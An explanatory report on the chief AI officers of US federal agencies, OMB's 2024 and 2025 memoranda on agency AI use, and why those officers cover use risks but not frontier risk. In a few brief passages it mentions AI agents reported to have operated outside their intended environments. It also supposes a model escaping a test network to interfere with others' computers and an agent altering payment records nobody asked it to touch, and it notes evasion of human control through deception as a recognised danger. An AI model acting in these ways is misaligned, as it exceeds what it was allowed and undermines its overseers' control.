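# Chief AI Officers in Government Agencies and the Difference Between AI Use and AI Risk

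## What a chief AI officer is, and two meanings of AI risk

A chief AI officer (CAIO) promotes, coordinates and oversees the use of artificial intelligence within an agency of the United States executive branch. The officer advises the head of the agency on AI, keeps a list of the agency's AI uses, and checks that safeguards are in place where an AI system affects people's rights or safety. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, requires each agency to designate a CAIO. The current rules are in OMB's 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which officials usually cite as M-25-21.

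The requirement to have a chief AI officer applies to nearly the whole executive branch, including the cabinet departments, the military departments, government corporations and the Executive Office of the President. It also covers the independent regulatory agencies, which a 2020 presidential order on government AI had left out. A few bodies are exempt, including the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Election Commission, the government of the District of Columbia, and government-owned laboratories run by contractors.

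An agency may give the post to an existing official, such as its chief information officer or chief data officer, provided that person has significant expertise in AI. The Consumer Product Safety Commission did so in October 2026. Its chief data officer took on the second title and kept the first, according to MeriTalk's *CPSC Names Beth Puchek Chief AI Officer*. Her task as CAIO is to identify, deploy and govern technologies that improve the commission's operations and its use of data. That description does not cover the companies that build AI models or what people outside the commission do with them.

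### How the post came about

The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue guidance on how agencies use AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required every agency to name a chief AI officer. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, set out the officers' duties on 28 March 2024 and gave agencies 60 days to fill the post. OMB told agencies that already had such an officer to consider whether that person needed more authority. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025).

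President Trump revoked Biden's order at the start of his second term, in January 2025. As Brookings points out, the revocation did not address what agencies had already done under the order, so the officers stayed in place for the time being. On 23 January Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, ordering his advisers to review every action that agencies had taken under the revoked order. That review could have ended the post, but on 3 April 2025 OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which directed the head of each agency to "retain or designate" a CAIO within 60 days.

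Officials advertised a change in emphasis. The White House (2025) presented the new policy as an end to needless bureaucratic restrictions, and a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk described the officers as "change agents and AI advocates". Brookings judged the continuity between the two administrations' memoranda more striking than the differences, which seems right about the CAIO's existence and general purpose.

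The title of the 2023 order covered both the development and the use of AI, but the duties it gave CAIOs concerned use. OMB's 2024 summary listed those duties as coordinating the agency's use of AI, promoting innovation, and managing risks from the use of AI, along with some responsibilities set by earlier orders. The administration that created the post across government was also interested in how companies build AI, but it did not ask these officers to oversee AI development.

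### Developers, deployers and the frontier

A *developer* is an organisation that builds an AI model. It collects data, trains the model on it, and then sells access to the model or publishes it for others to run. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the model. One organisation can be both, as when a federal agency's engineers build a model for the agency's own use. But agencies mostly buy or rent models from private companies, so they are mostly deployers.

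A developer determines what a model can do, within the limits of the developer's skill, and who may have it. A deployer decides which job to give the model, whose files it reads, and whether a person reviews the results before anyone acts on them. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numerical values that determine its outputs) gives up most of its control over who runs the model afterwards.

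A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write software and summarise a medical file without separate training for each. A frontier model this year may be ordinary in two years. The government has also created an official category with a similar name and a much narrower meaning. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, roughly their skill at attacking and defending computer systems. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". A model with alarming knowledge of biology but little hacking ability would not qualify, though most people who work on AI safety would still call it a frontier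 model.

*Frontier risk* is the risk of very large harm from frontier models, whoever runs them. A person could use a model to do deliberate damage more easily (misuse), a model could take a course that its operator did not intend and cannot readily stop (loss of control), or a model could fail at something a great many people depend on (accident). How likely these harms are, and how soon they could happen, is disputed, but legislators now cite events as well as forecasts. ExecutiveGov's *Trump to Launch 'AI Force,' Name AI 'Czar'* describes a bipartisan group of ten House members who pressed their leaders to speed up AI bills, citing recent incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own) had operated outside their intended environments.

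On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (the order's text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). AI researchers have long used the term differently, for a theoretical stage at which machines surpass human intellect in every domain (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*). That possibility is one of the main concerns about frontier risk. In the order, the term covers exactly what existing law defines as artificial intelligence, so it can include a program that sorts application forms. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute. The order does start work on a proposed new definition, due in late November 2026, which only Congress could enact.

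Job titles have not settled down either. A State Department cable extended the new wording to official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office but left its existing programmes unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Consumer Product Safety Commission called Puchek its chief artificial intelligence officer and put her in charge of its super intelligence strategy, which covers the commission's ordinary data and software. A reader who took "super intelligence" in its older sense would think the commission was planning for machines beyond human ability.

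### One model, two risks

People in Washington also use the phrase "AI risk" for two different things, and a single example is enough to pull them apart.

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits rents a frontier model from a private developer to help decide claims. A woman applies with forty pages of medical records. The model reads them, writes a summary for the claims examiner and recommends a denial. It has misread one date, so her injury seems to fall outside the period the programme covers. The examiner has a long queue that day and follows the recommendation, and the woman loses income she is legally entitled to.

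This is an example of what OMB calls *risks from the use of AI*, meaning that a decision or action may go wrong because an agency relied on AI to make or inform it. The risk exists whether an examiner signed the letter or the software sent it without review. It also does not depend on a powerful model. A small statistical model that scores applications could have wrongly denied the claim too, and under OMB's rules no system is too technically simple to count as AI.

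The developer also sells access to the same model to thousands of other customers. One of them, a criminal group, uses it to find a flaw in an electricity company's control software, and several million people lose power in winter. Harm could also happen without anyone intending it. For example, the developer sets the model to work on a long task inside a closed test network, and the model finds a way out and begins to interfere with strangers' computers. Both events would be examples of frontier risk. The benefits agency would have had no part in either, and the woman with the medical records would lose power in the blackout whether or not the agency had bought the model.

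The two risks have little in common. If the agency cancels its contract, the model can no longer wrongly deny its claimants' benefits, but the electricity company is no safer than before. The agency can test the model on a thousand old claims with known outcomes to learn how often it makes mistakes, but even with a perfect score, it would learn almost nothing about whether the model can break into a power company. A model far too weak to threaten any power grid could still deny thousands of valid claims.

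The remedies differ as well. A claimant can ask for a person to review her file, and the agency can correct the error and pay what it owes. It can then adjust the model or go back to doing the work by hand. Someone who loses heating in a blackout has no agency decision to appeal, and the harm has already happened by the time anyone knows which model the attackers used.

The CAIO is responsible for the wrongly denied claim. The officer must make sure that the agency knows where it uses AI, has examined the uses that matter most, and can stop any that do not work properly, but does not decide claims. OMB gives the CAIO no responsibility for the blackout. Executive Order 14409 assigned work on the cyber side of frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security and others, without mentioning CAIOs. Wider questions have gone for now to a White House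 task force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

People arguing about AI policy can have different kinds of risk in mind. In September 2026, while the ten House members were citing agents that had slipped out of their environments, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on television that "AI regulation should be use case and sector specific". ExecutiveGov lists his examples as drone delivery, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostics. His principle suits the benefits claim, since somebody chose that use and an agency that understands benefits is in charge of it. It is much harder to apply to the blackout, because no regulator approved "attacking an electricity company" as a use case, and the ability to do it came with a model that people bought for other reasons.

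The two meanings of AI risk sometimes overlap. Suppose the benefits agency lets the model work as an agent that can open case files and change payment records, and the model starts altering records nobody asked it to touch. The CAIO is responsible for this because the agency is relying on AI to carry out its own actions. It is also a small instance of loss of control, which people worry about on a larger scale with frontier models. Such overlaps will probably become more common as agencies give capable models more access to their systems. Even so, the CAIO would be responsible only for what the model did while the agency was using it. If the same model misbehaved in the same way at a bank, the CAIO would have no duty to act on it, or even to find out.

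Why do chief AI officers' duties cover only their own agency's use of AI, when the models they bring in are often the same ones that cause concern elsewhere? And could OMB or Congress extend those duties to frontier risk, given that an officer can block their agency from using a model but cannot stop anyone else from running it?

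## Why the post covers only an agency's own use of AI

OMB manages federal agencies. It can tell the Department of Veterans Affairs how to test software that schedules appointments, but it has no general power to tell a software company how to build that software. Chief AI officers get their duties from OMB, so those duties can't extend beyond OMB's authority.

OMB stated the limit in a footnote to M-25-21, repeating a sentence from M-24-10. The memorandum "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and gives members of the public neither rights nor obligations. The footnote is mainly about lawsuits, since OMB wanted the rest of its rules to stay in force if a court blocked one of them. Under this limit, the woman in the benefits example whose claim was wrongly denied probably could not sue the agency for breaking OMB's rules on AI, though she would keep any right of appeal that other laws give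 her. The developer of the model could not break the rules, because they impose no duties on it.

### The laws behind the memoranda

When OMB issued M-24-10, it explained its authority in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which replies to 208 written comments on a November 2023 draft. One commenter doubted that OMB could lawfully order agencies to stop using AI that did not meet its requirements. OMB cited two recent laws and some older ones, all of which concern what agencies do. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress directed OMB to send every agency head a memorandum on the agency's use of AI. In the Advancing American AI Act, two years later, Congress let OMB's director take up other issues relevant to appropriate use and to the protection of privacy and government data. The older laws allow OMB to set binding policies on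 how agencies manage information and technology.

OMB followed the statutes closely even on small points. A commenter complained that the draft's definition of AI did not match the one in Executive Order 14110. OMB kept the draft's definition because it came from the AI in Government Act, the law that required OMB to write the guidance.

A few commenters wanted the risk rules to bind state and local governments that run federally funded programmes, by attaching conditions to the money. OMB declined, saying "the focus is on agencies' own use of AI", and only encouraged agencies to consider its practices when setting funding criteria. OMB thus left out even state offices that process claims with federal money, which are much closer to federal agencies than AI laboratories are.

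OMB was just as careful about the companies that supply agencies. In M-24-10, OMB told CAIOs to help bring systems that might not comply into line before the rules took effect, and suggested asking suppliers to help "voluntarily", for instance by improving documentation or doing more testing. If a supplier refused, the agency's remedy was to stop using the product.

### Two tracks in one executive order

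A president has powers that OMB lacks, and Biden used some of them on AI companies in Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Section 4 of the order covers the safety of AI technology, whoever builds it. The requirement to have a chief AI officer comes from Section 10, which covers the federal government's use of AI.

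The main term in section 4 is *dual-use foundation model*. Biden defined this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, which does well, or could easily do well after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. He gave three examples of such tasks:

- making it much easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
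- finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets;
- evading human control through deception.

The first two are forms of misuse and the third is loss of control, so the definition comes close to describing frontier risk. A model still met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of the models Biden had in mind.

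Biden divided the work on these models among several departments. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model's answers could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. The Department of Homeland Security had to study how AI could help people develop weapons of these kinds and recommend to the president ways to regulate or oversee the models involved. The Defense Department had to commission a biosecurity study from the National Academies. Section 4 also covers AI in critical infrastructure and models whose weights anyone can download.

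The Commerce Department also had to collect reports from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or intended to, whether or not an agency ever used the model. The company had to report its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests. Until NIST published its guidelines, the company had to include the results of any tests it had run on certain dangers, such as the model's ability to help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or copy itself. Until the Commerce Department set a more refined threshold, these duties applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences.

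Biden based the company reports on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. He based related rules on cloud providers with foreign customers on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, the testing and reporting rules might not affect most AI systems, since they covered only models that posed a serious risk and met technical criteria. Still, these defence and emergency laws let Biden impose duties on private developers. He gave those powers to the Secretary of Commerce, not to OMB or chief AI officers.

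In Section 10, titled "Advancing Federal Government Use of AI", Biden gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance, and OMB issued M-24-10 on the last day. The guidance had to require a CAIO at each agency, whose responsibilities would include "managing risks from their agency's use of AI". Section 10 therefore set the scope of the post before OMB wrote the guidance.

The two tracks overlapped in only a few places. One was the White House AI Council, which Biden created to coordinate AI policy across the government. His deputy chief of staff for policy chaired it, and the 28 other members Biden listed were senior officials, including department heads and OMB's director but no chief AI officer. The officers had a separate council, chaired by OMB, that dealt with AI in agencies' own programmes and operations. Biden also asked OMB to recommend ways for agencies to get outside testing of generative AI,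 including red-teaming.

AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents, classifies the order as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector. That is accurate for most of the order's thirteen sections, but a reader who relied on it would miss the reports that section 4 requires from companies.

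Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Chief AI Officers it had created remained. The AI in Government Act still required OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, and OMB cited that requirement in M-25-21. The section on frontier models lost its legal force, because the Defense Production Act had allowed Biden to demand reports from developers but did not require his successor to do so.

### How OMB defined the risk

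OMB drew the boundary again in its guidance, this time through definitions. In M-24-10, it told agencies to give due attention to all aspects of AI, but said the memorandum itself addressed only "a subset of AI risks". That phrase was not in the 2023 draft, which referred simply to risks arising from the use of AI.

OMB calls this subset *risks from the use of AI*, which include the wrongly denied claim. The 2024 definition covers the chance that a decision or action influenced or carried out by AI will be ineffective, unsafe, inequitable, unfair, opaque, unaccountable, inappropriate or unlawful.

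Within that boundary, OMB's definition is broad. A risk counts even when a human reviews the decision, as in the benefits example, and even when the decision is hard to notice, as when a program silently takes no action. It also counts when the people affected do not know that AI played a part. But a model that plays no part in any agency's decisions poses no risk of this kind, however dangerous its abilities.

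The definition ends by saying that it "does not include all risks associated with AI". OMB's examples of excluded risks were the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data used to train AI models or entered into them. It did not mention weapons or loss of control. Frontier risk falls outside the definition anyway, because a criminal's attack on an electricity company, for example, is not an agency's decision or action.

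In M-25-21, OMB kept the definition almost word for word, including the caveat. It removed "equity" from the list, moved the definition from the glossary to an explanatory part near the end, and dropped the phrase about a subset. None of these changes widens the officers' job. OMB also reminded agencies that their safeguards should be "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use", but much frontier risk comes from uses that neither the buyer nor the seller intends.

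Some commenters on the 2023 draft of OMB's rules wanted fixed tiers of risk, as in the European Union's AI Act. OMB instead built the rules around particular decisions, partly because the risk from using AI is "heavily context dependent". It gave an example when responding to another proposal, to fold the AI rules into FedRAMP, a federal programme that assesses the security of cloud services to a common standard so that each agency need not start from nothing. An agency using a program to summarise text would need very different tests depending on whether the program summarises news articles or applications for veterans' benefits, and a general security check would not identify the tests needed.

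This argument works well for benefits claims but less well for a model's capabilities. A model that can find flaws in an electricity company's control software can do so whichever agency buys it and for whatever purpose. One central test of such capabilities would be better than separate tests by dozens of agencies.

OMB was not weighing that question in 2024, however. It sorted the comments under 27 topics, none of which was catastrophic risk from powerful models. If any of the 208 submissions raised that risk, OMB did not say so.

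Some commenters asked OMB to keep agencies from adopting more AI until the government had finished the preliminary actions in the rest of Biden's order, especially those on health care. OMB refused because promoting innovation was a core aim of the memorandum. Others wanted a way to tell genuine government information from AI fakes, and OMB referred them to section 4 of the order, which called for separate work on the subject.

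### What the memoranda exclude

OMB did not rely on definitions alone. Both memoranda contain the same four exclusions, of which the 2023 draft had only the first. The rules do not govern an agency when it is:

1. making law or policy about AI outside the government, as when a transport regulator writes rules for self-driving cars;
2. assessing a particular AI product because the provider is the target, or potential target, of an enforcement or national security action;
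3. developing tests, measures and standards for AI that the public or the whole government will use;
4. using AI for basic or applied research, unless the purpose is to develop a particular application for the agency.

OMB explained that the rules don't apply when an agency examines an AI tool to see whether it breaks the law, but they do apply when the agency uses the same tool to investigate someone else.

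In the first three situations the agency deals with AI as a regulator, an investigator or a tester, and does not rely on what the AI produces. In research it may rely on the AI, but to learn something rather than to run its operations. Most of what a government could do about frontier risk also falls under these activities. It could regulate developers, investigate them, design tests for their models, or pay for research into making models safer. So OMB's rules give a CAIO no responsibility for such work, even when the CAIO's own department does it.

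M-25-21 differs in a few details. OMB added a footnote to the exclusion on regulation that refers agencies to M-21-06, a November 2020 memorandum on regulatory approaches to AI outside the government. OMB's guidance to regulators on private AI is therefore in a separate document that predates the CAIO requirement. OMB also removed a footnote from the exclusion on general tests. The 2024 footnote had given methods for red-teaming AI as an example.

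Neither memorandum applies to AI that is part of a *National Security System*, a federal information system for intelligence, military or similar work. OMB had little choice in 2024, because Biden had excluded such systems in section 10 of his order and promised a separate memorandum for them. Many commenters still objected, fearing that agencies would use the label to shield policing or immigration tools with only a slight connection to national security. OMB replied that federal law limits the grounds for using the label and that labeled systems must meet stringent security controls.

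Commenters also pressed OMB about "dual-use systems", meaning agency systems with both national security and ordinary functions, not dual-use foundation models. OMB did not change the exclusion.

Biden's instruction ended with his order, but OMB kept the exclusion for national security systems in 2025. It explained that other policies govern these systems, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The exclusion applies only to those systems, so the Defense Department must follow OMB's rules for the rest of its AI, although it need not list each use in a public inventory. OMB encourages intelligence agencies to apply its minimum safeguards but does not require them to.

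### Where the wording came closest to frontier risk

Some of the language in M-24-10 could give the impression that chief AI officers dealt with catastrophic risk. OMB then had two classes of serious use, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. AI was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. The definition included biological and chemical harms, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be safety-impacting included the control of dams, electrical grids and nuclear reactors.

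Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model covers similar dangers, but OMB's rules apply only when the agency itself uses the AI. If a federal agency lets AI control the gates of a dam, its CAIO has a use of AI to review. If an outsider uses AI to break into the controls and open the gates, the same valley floods, but OMB's AI rules don't cover the attacker's model.

OMB's list of factors that can create risks from the use of AI widens the CAIO's job slightly, because it includes outputs that "lower the barrier for people to take intentional and harmful actions". Biden had used very similar words about weapons. Suppose an agency puts a chatbot on its website and a visitor gets it to explain how to make a poison. OMB gave no example of this kind, but on a natural reading the agency's own AI has made a harmful act easier and the CAIO should deal with it. If the visitor gets the same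 explanation from the developer's own app, the CAIO has no role because no agency has used the AI.

OMB came closest to addressing frontier risk in its advice on buying AI. In M-24-10, it encouraged agencies to put risk requirements into contracts for generative AI, "particularly for dual-use foundation models". These could include adequate testing and safeguards, the results of red-teaming, and relevant NIST standards, including those Biden had ordered in section 4. An agency that followed this advice would have used its purchasing power to get evidence from a frontier developer about the model itself, not only about the agency's planned use of it.

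But agencies could ignore this advice, since OMB chose only to recommend contract terms here and leave firmer ones to later guidance. The dangers OMB mentioned for red-teaming were discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe or deceptive outputs. "Unsafe" might include instructions for a weapon, but most of the list concerns bad answers to ordinary users. The only other advice about dual-use foundation models concerned their carbon emissions and resource consumption.

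OMB's lack of power over companies does not fully explain this narrow scope, because choosing a supplier is an agency decision, and the laws that OMB cited are about agency decisions. OMB considered the wider dangers of the models that agencies buy but only offered encouragement on the subject, and it could probably have said more.

In M-25-21, OMB merged the two classes of serious use into one, *high-impact AI*, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The passages closest to frontier risk changed as follows.

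| Subject | OMB, M-24-10 (2024) | OMB, M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and pathogens | Definition names biological and chemical harms; list of presumed uses includes control of the transport, safety, design or development of hazardous agents | Definition refers to human health and safety; list keeps hazardous agents and adds their "use" |
| Infrastructure | Names dams, grids, nuclear reactors, water systems and voting | Refers to "safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure"; does not name voting |
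| Climate and environment | Part of the definition | Absent |
| Outputs that make deliberate harm easier | Listed as a source of risk | Still listed |
| Dual-use foundation models | Advice on contracts, testing and emissions | Absent |
| Red-teaming | Recommended for contracts | Absent |

The 2025 memorandum still covers physical dangers from an agency's own AI, such as a faulty program in a laboratory that handles pathogens, but it no longer gives advice about frontier models as a class. OMB still encouraged agencies to document the known capabilities and limits of the AI they buy and to test how well suppliers' risk measures work, and its advice was the same for a frontier model as for a simple scoring program.

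### Five cases

Three questions are enough to sort most cases under M-25-21. Does an agency, or someone acting for it, develop, buy or use the AI? Does an exclusion apply? If the rules apply, is the AI's output a principal basis for a decision or action with a serious effect on rights or safety?

When a Veterans Affairs hospital uses a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the rules apply. OMB presumes the tool to be high-impact because the list of presumed uses includes patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. If nurses rank the patients themselves and look at the tool's ranking only afterwards, the agency may be able to rebut the presumption by showing in writing that the output is not a principal basis for any decision. When a private hospital uses the same tool, no agency's chief AI officer is responsible for it, even if it makes the same mistakes.

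A chatbot that helps agency staff write emails and summarise reports also comes under the rules, but is not normally high-impact. OMB expects each agency to have a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, and that policy would be the main control. The same chatbot can become high-impact if a claims examiner starts pasting in applicants' files and following its recommendations, because its output is then a principal basis for decisions about benefits.

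OMB adopted a statutory definition of "AI system" that excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as word processors. An agency might therefore argue that a writing assistant built into its office software is exempt. The argument looks weak, since OMB set the memorandum's scope in terms of "AI" and not "AI systems", but the text does not rule it out.

OMB's rules do not cover a company training a frontier model for general sale, however capable the model is and however many agencies want to buy it. While Biden's order was in force, the company would have had to report a large enough training run to the Commerce Department, but CAIOs had no role in that process. The rules do cover AI developed on an agency's behalf, so if the company were building a model for an agency, the agency's CAIO would have to examine what the agency planned to do with it.

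The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, is a harder case. If CAISI develops a general method for measuring how well models can write software for cyberattacks, the exclusion for tests and standards plainly applies. The exclusion less clearly covers running that method on one company's model, because OMB excluded the development of tests and did not mention carrying them out. The better reading is that this testing is also outside the rules, because the testers make the model produce attack software to judge the model, and nobody in the department relies on that software for the department's work.

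The exclusion would not apply if CAISI tested a model to help one agency decide whether the model could do a particular job. OMB made this clear in 2024 by limiting the exclusion to tests for general use, as opposed to tests for "a particular agency application". It dropped those words in 2025, though the exclusion still refers to use by the public or the government as a whole. If CAISI's own staff use a chatbot to draft their reports, that use falls under the ordinary duties of the Commerce Department's chief AI officer.

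A military program that proposes targets to a commander is almost certainly part of a National Security System, so it falls under the Pentagon's own policies and not OMB's rules. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses does include "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" where they could cause significant injury, but that entry can matter only for systems that are not National Security Systems, and OMB did not say which ones it had in mind. A program's potential for harm therefore does not determine whether the rules cover it. They would normally cover software that the same department uses to screen applicants for civilian jobs, and OMB would presume that software to be high-impact.

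## How an agency reviews a high-impact use of AI

Suppose the benefits agency in the earlier example adds a second model to look for fraud. The agency and all its figures are invented. The model screens 200,000 claims, of which 2%, or 4,000, are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the fraudulent claims (3,600) and wrongly flags 5% of the 196,000 honest ones (9,800), so only about 27% of the 13,400 claims it flags are fraudulent. A vendor could still truthfully call the model 95% accurate, because it classifies 189,800 of the 200,000 claims correctly, but a model that never flagged any claim would be 98% accurate.

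Under M-25-21, the agency must review this model before using it and keep checking it afterwards. The CAIO sets up most of the procedure, but other officials make many of the decisions.

### Listing the use and classifying it

The CAIO maintains the agency's inventory of AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI for its work, so one model can have several entries. The agency must list the fraud screen while still buying or developing it, and keep it listed until the inventory after its retirement. The entry gives the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, the supplier, the data behind it and whether it involves personal information. OMB provides no field for the model's name or for what else it can do.

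For 20 common uses of commercial software, including drafting documents and writing code, an agency only has to certify each year that it has such uses, unless a particular use is high-impact. An agency that gives thousands of staff a frontier chatbot for drafting could report that use in one line.

Next, the agency decides whether the use is high-impact. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including one that covers detecting fraud in government services. An official who thinks the fraud screen is an exception must put the reasons in writing and notify the CAIO. The CAIO doesn't have to approve the determination but can overturn it at any time, and must give it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of the determination where the law allows.

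If flagging a claim also freezes the person's payments until an investigator can review it, the model's output is the principal basis for the freeze, and the use is high-impact. The official would probably argue that the model only suggests which claims to look at and that investigators decide what is fraud. That may be true of the finding of fraud, but the freeze takes effect before an investigator reviews the claim.

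In the 2025 inventories, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many agencies said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings called that definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover tools that contribute very little.

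The same question arises in hiring. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, said that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants was probably not. OPM likely wanted to make it easier for agencies to use AI in hiring, as the headline of FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) suggests.

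The law firm DLA Piper (2025) sees an advantage in classifying AI by its outputs and use, because regulators have struggled to say which technologies are risky in themselves.

### The minimum practices

OMB requires seven minimum practices for high-impact AI, including testing before deployment that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". Suppose the supplier tested the fraud model on 1,000 old claims, half of them fraudulent. The model would have caught 450 frauds and wrongly flagged 25 honest claims, so 95% of its flags would have been right. At the agency, only 27% are right, because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1. A test on a realistic mix of claims would reveal the lower figure. If the agency has no access to the model itself, it must test another way, such as by sending the supplier test claims and getting the results back.

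The agency must also complete an impact assessment before deployment. It covers the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit compared with existing methods, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. The assessment should include the 9,800 wrongly flagged claims and the time needed to review all 13,400 flags. If investigators can clear 50 flags a day, the review will take 268 working days, more than a working year.

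The assessment must also describe any planned remedy. For example, the agency might set a stricter threshold, so that the model flags only 1% of honest claims but catches only 70% of the fraud. The model would flag 2,800 fraudulent and 1,960 honest claims, so 59% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 1,200 frauds instead of 400. OMB sets no maximum error rate, so the agency has to choose the threshold itself.

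Someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must then review the assessment, under a process the CAIO establishes. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) points out that M-24-10 had given this job to the CAIO or an advisory board. A competent reviewer would ask why the supplier's 95% had become 27%. The agency must keep the reviewer's comments on file and show them to the official who accepts the risk, but that official need not resolve them.

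An official, who need not be the CAIO, accepts the risk by signing the assessment. OMB wants agencies to give this power to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to choose people who are accountable for the results of the work. The head of the fraud programme could therefore sign for the fraud screen. That person understands the claims best, but also has the most to gain from a tool that seems to catch fraud.

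Four of the other practices concern the people who use the AI or are subject to it:

- The agency must train its operators, who in this case need to know that most flags are wrong.
- It must provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe, such as a rule that no payment stops until a person has looked at the claim.
- People affected must have a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency can use its existing appeals process.
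- Staff and the public must have a way to comment on the system, again where appropriate.

The remaining practice is monitoring, which is needed because a model's results can get worse even if the model doesn't change. If fraud fell from 2% of claims to 1%, the model would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 9,900 honest ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. The CAIO must set up processes to measure how high-impact AI performs over time. In the fraud example, investigators would have to report which flags were wrong.

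The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has had trouble with this step. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, or TIGTA (2025), audited the AI models that help the IRS choose which tax returns to examine, and recommended that the IRS use the results of those examinations to monitor and refine the models. According to Accounting Today, the IRS agreed, subject to staffing constraints and new guidance it expected from the Treasury.

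If a high-impact use does not comply with the minimum practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI. OMB makes both the agency and its CAIO responsible for this. The benefits agency would switch off the fraud screen and go back to choosing claims by hand, while the rest of its claims system kept running. The agency must also have a plan for stopping the AI if it performs badly, and must stop using it for good if it cannot reduce the risk properly.

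### What the review does not cover

No step of the review requires the agency to find out whether the underlying model could help an attacker. The impact assessment covers "model capability", but only to establish whether the model is fit for its intended purpose.

OMB includes the evasion or manipulation of AI among the sources of risk. A good reviewer would therefore ask whether a fraudster could word a claim so that the model let it through. The answer helps the agency protect its fraud screen, but it doesn't show what the model could help a criminal do elsewhere.

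If the supplier had built the fraud screen on a frontier model that could also find flaws in an electricity company's software, the agency could complete the whole assessment without learning of that ability.

### Pilots and waivers

An agency can pilot a high-impact use without following all the minimum practices if the pilot is limited in scale and duration, but it must still apply the practices where practicable. The CAIO must certify that the pilot may go ahead, and the agency must track the certification centrally. People who may interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out "when possible".

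If the benefits agency ran a pilot on 5,000 typical claims, it could expect 335 flags, 90 of them correct. That would reveal the problem after 245 wrong flags instead of 9,800, and investigators could check all 335 flags by hand before anyone's payment stopped. Letting claimants opt out would defeat the purpose, since fraudsters would opt out. OMB doesn't specify how large a pilot can be or how long it can last, so a CAIO who certifies one loosely could leave a system running for years without the full safeguards.

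An agency can also be excused from a minimum practice by a waiver, which only the CAIO can grant. The CAIO cannot delegate this decision. The CAIO must consult other officials, assess the risks of that system in its context, and find in writing that following the practice would either increase risks to safety or rights overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". In the fraud example, the CAIO might waive public consultation because it would show fraudsters how the screen works.

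The CAIO must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking it, and certify each year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. OMB set 3 April 2026 as the deadline for the first summaries. If the use is too sensitive to publish, the agency must still say how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

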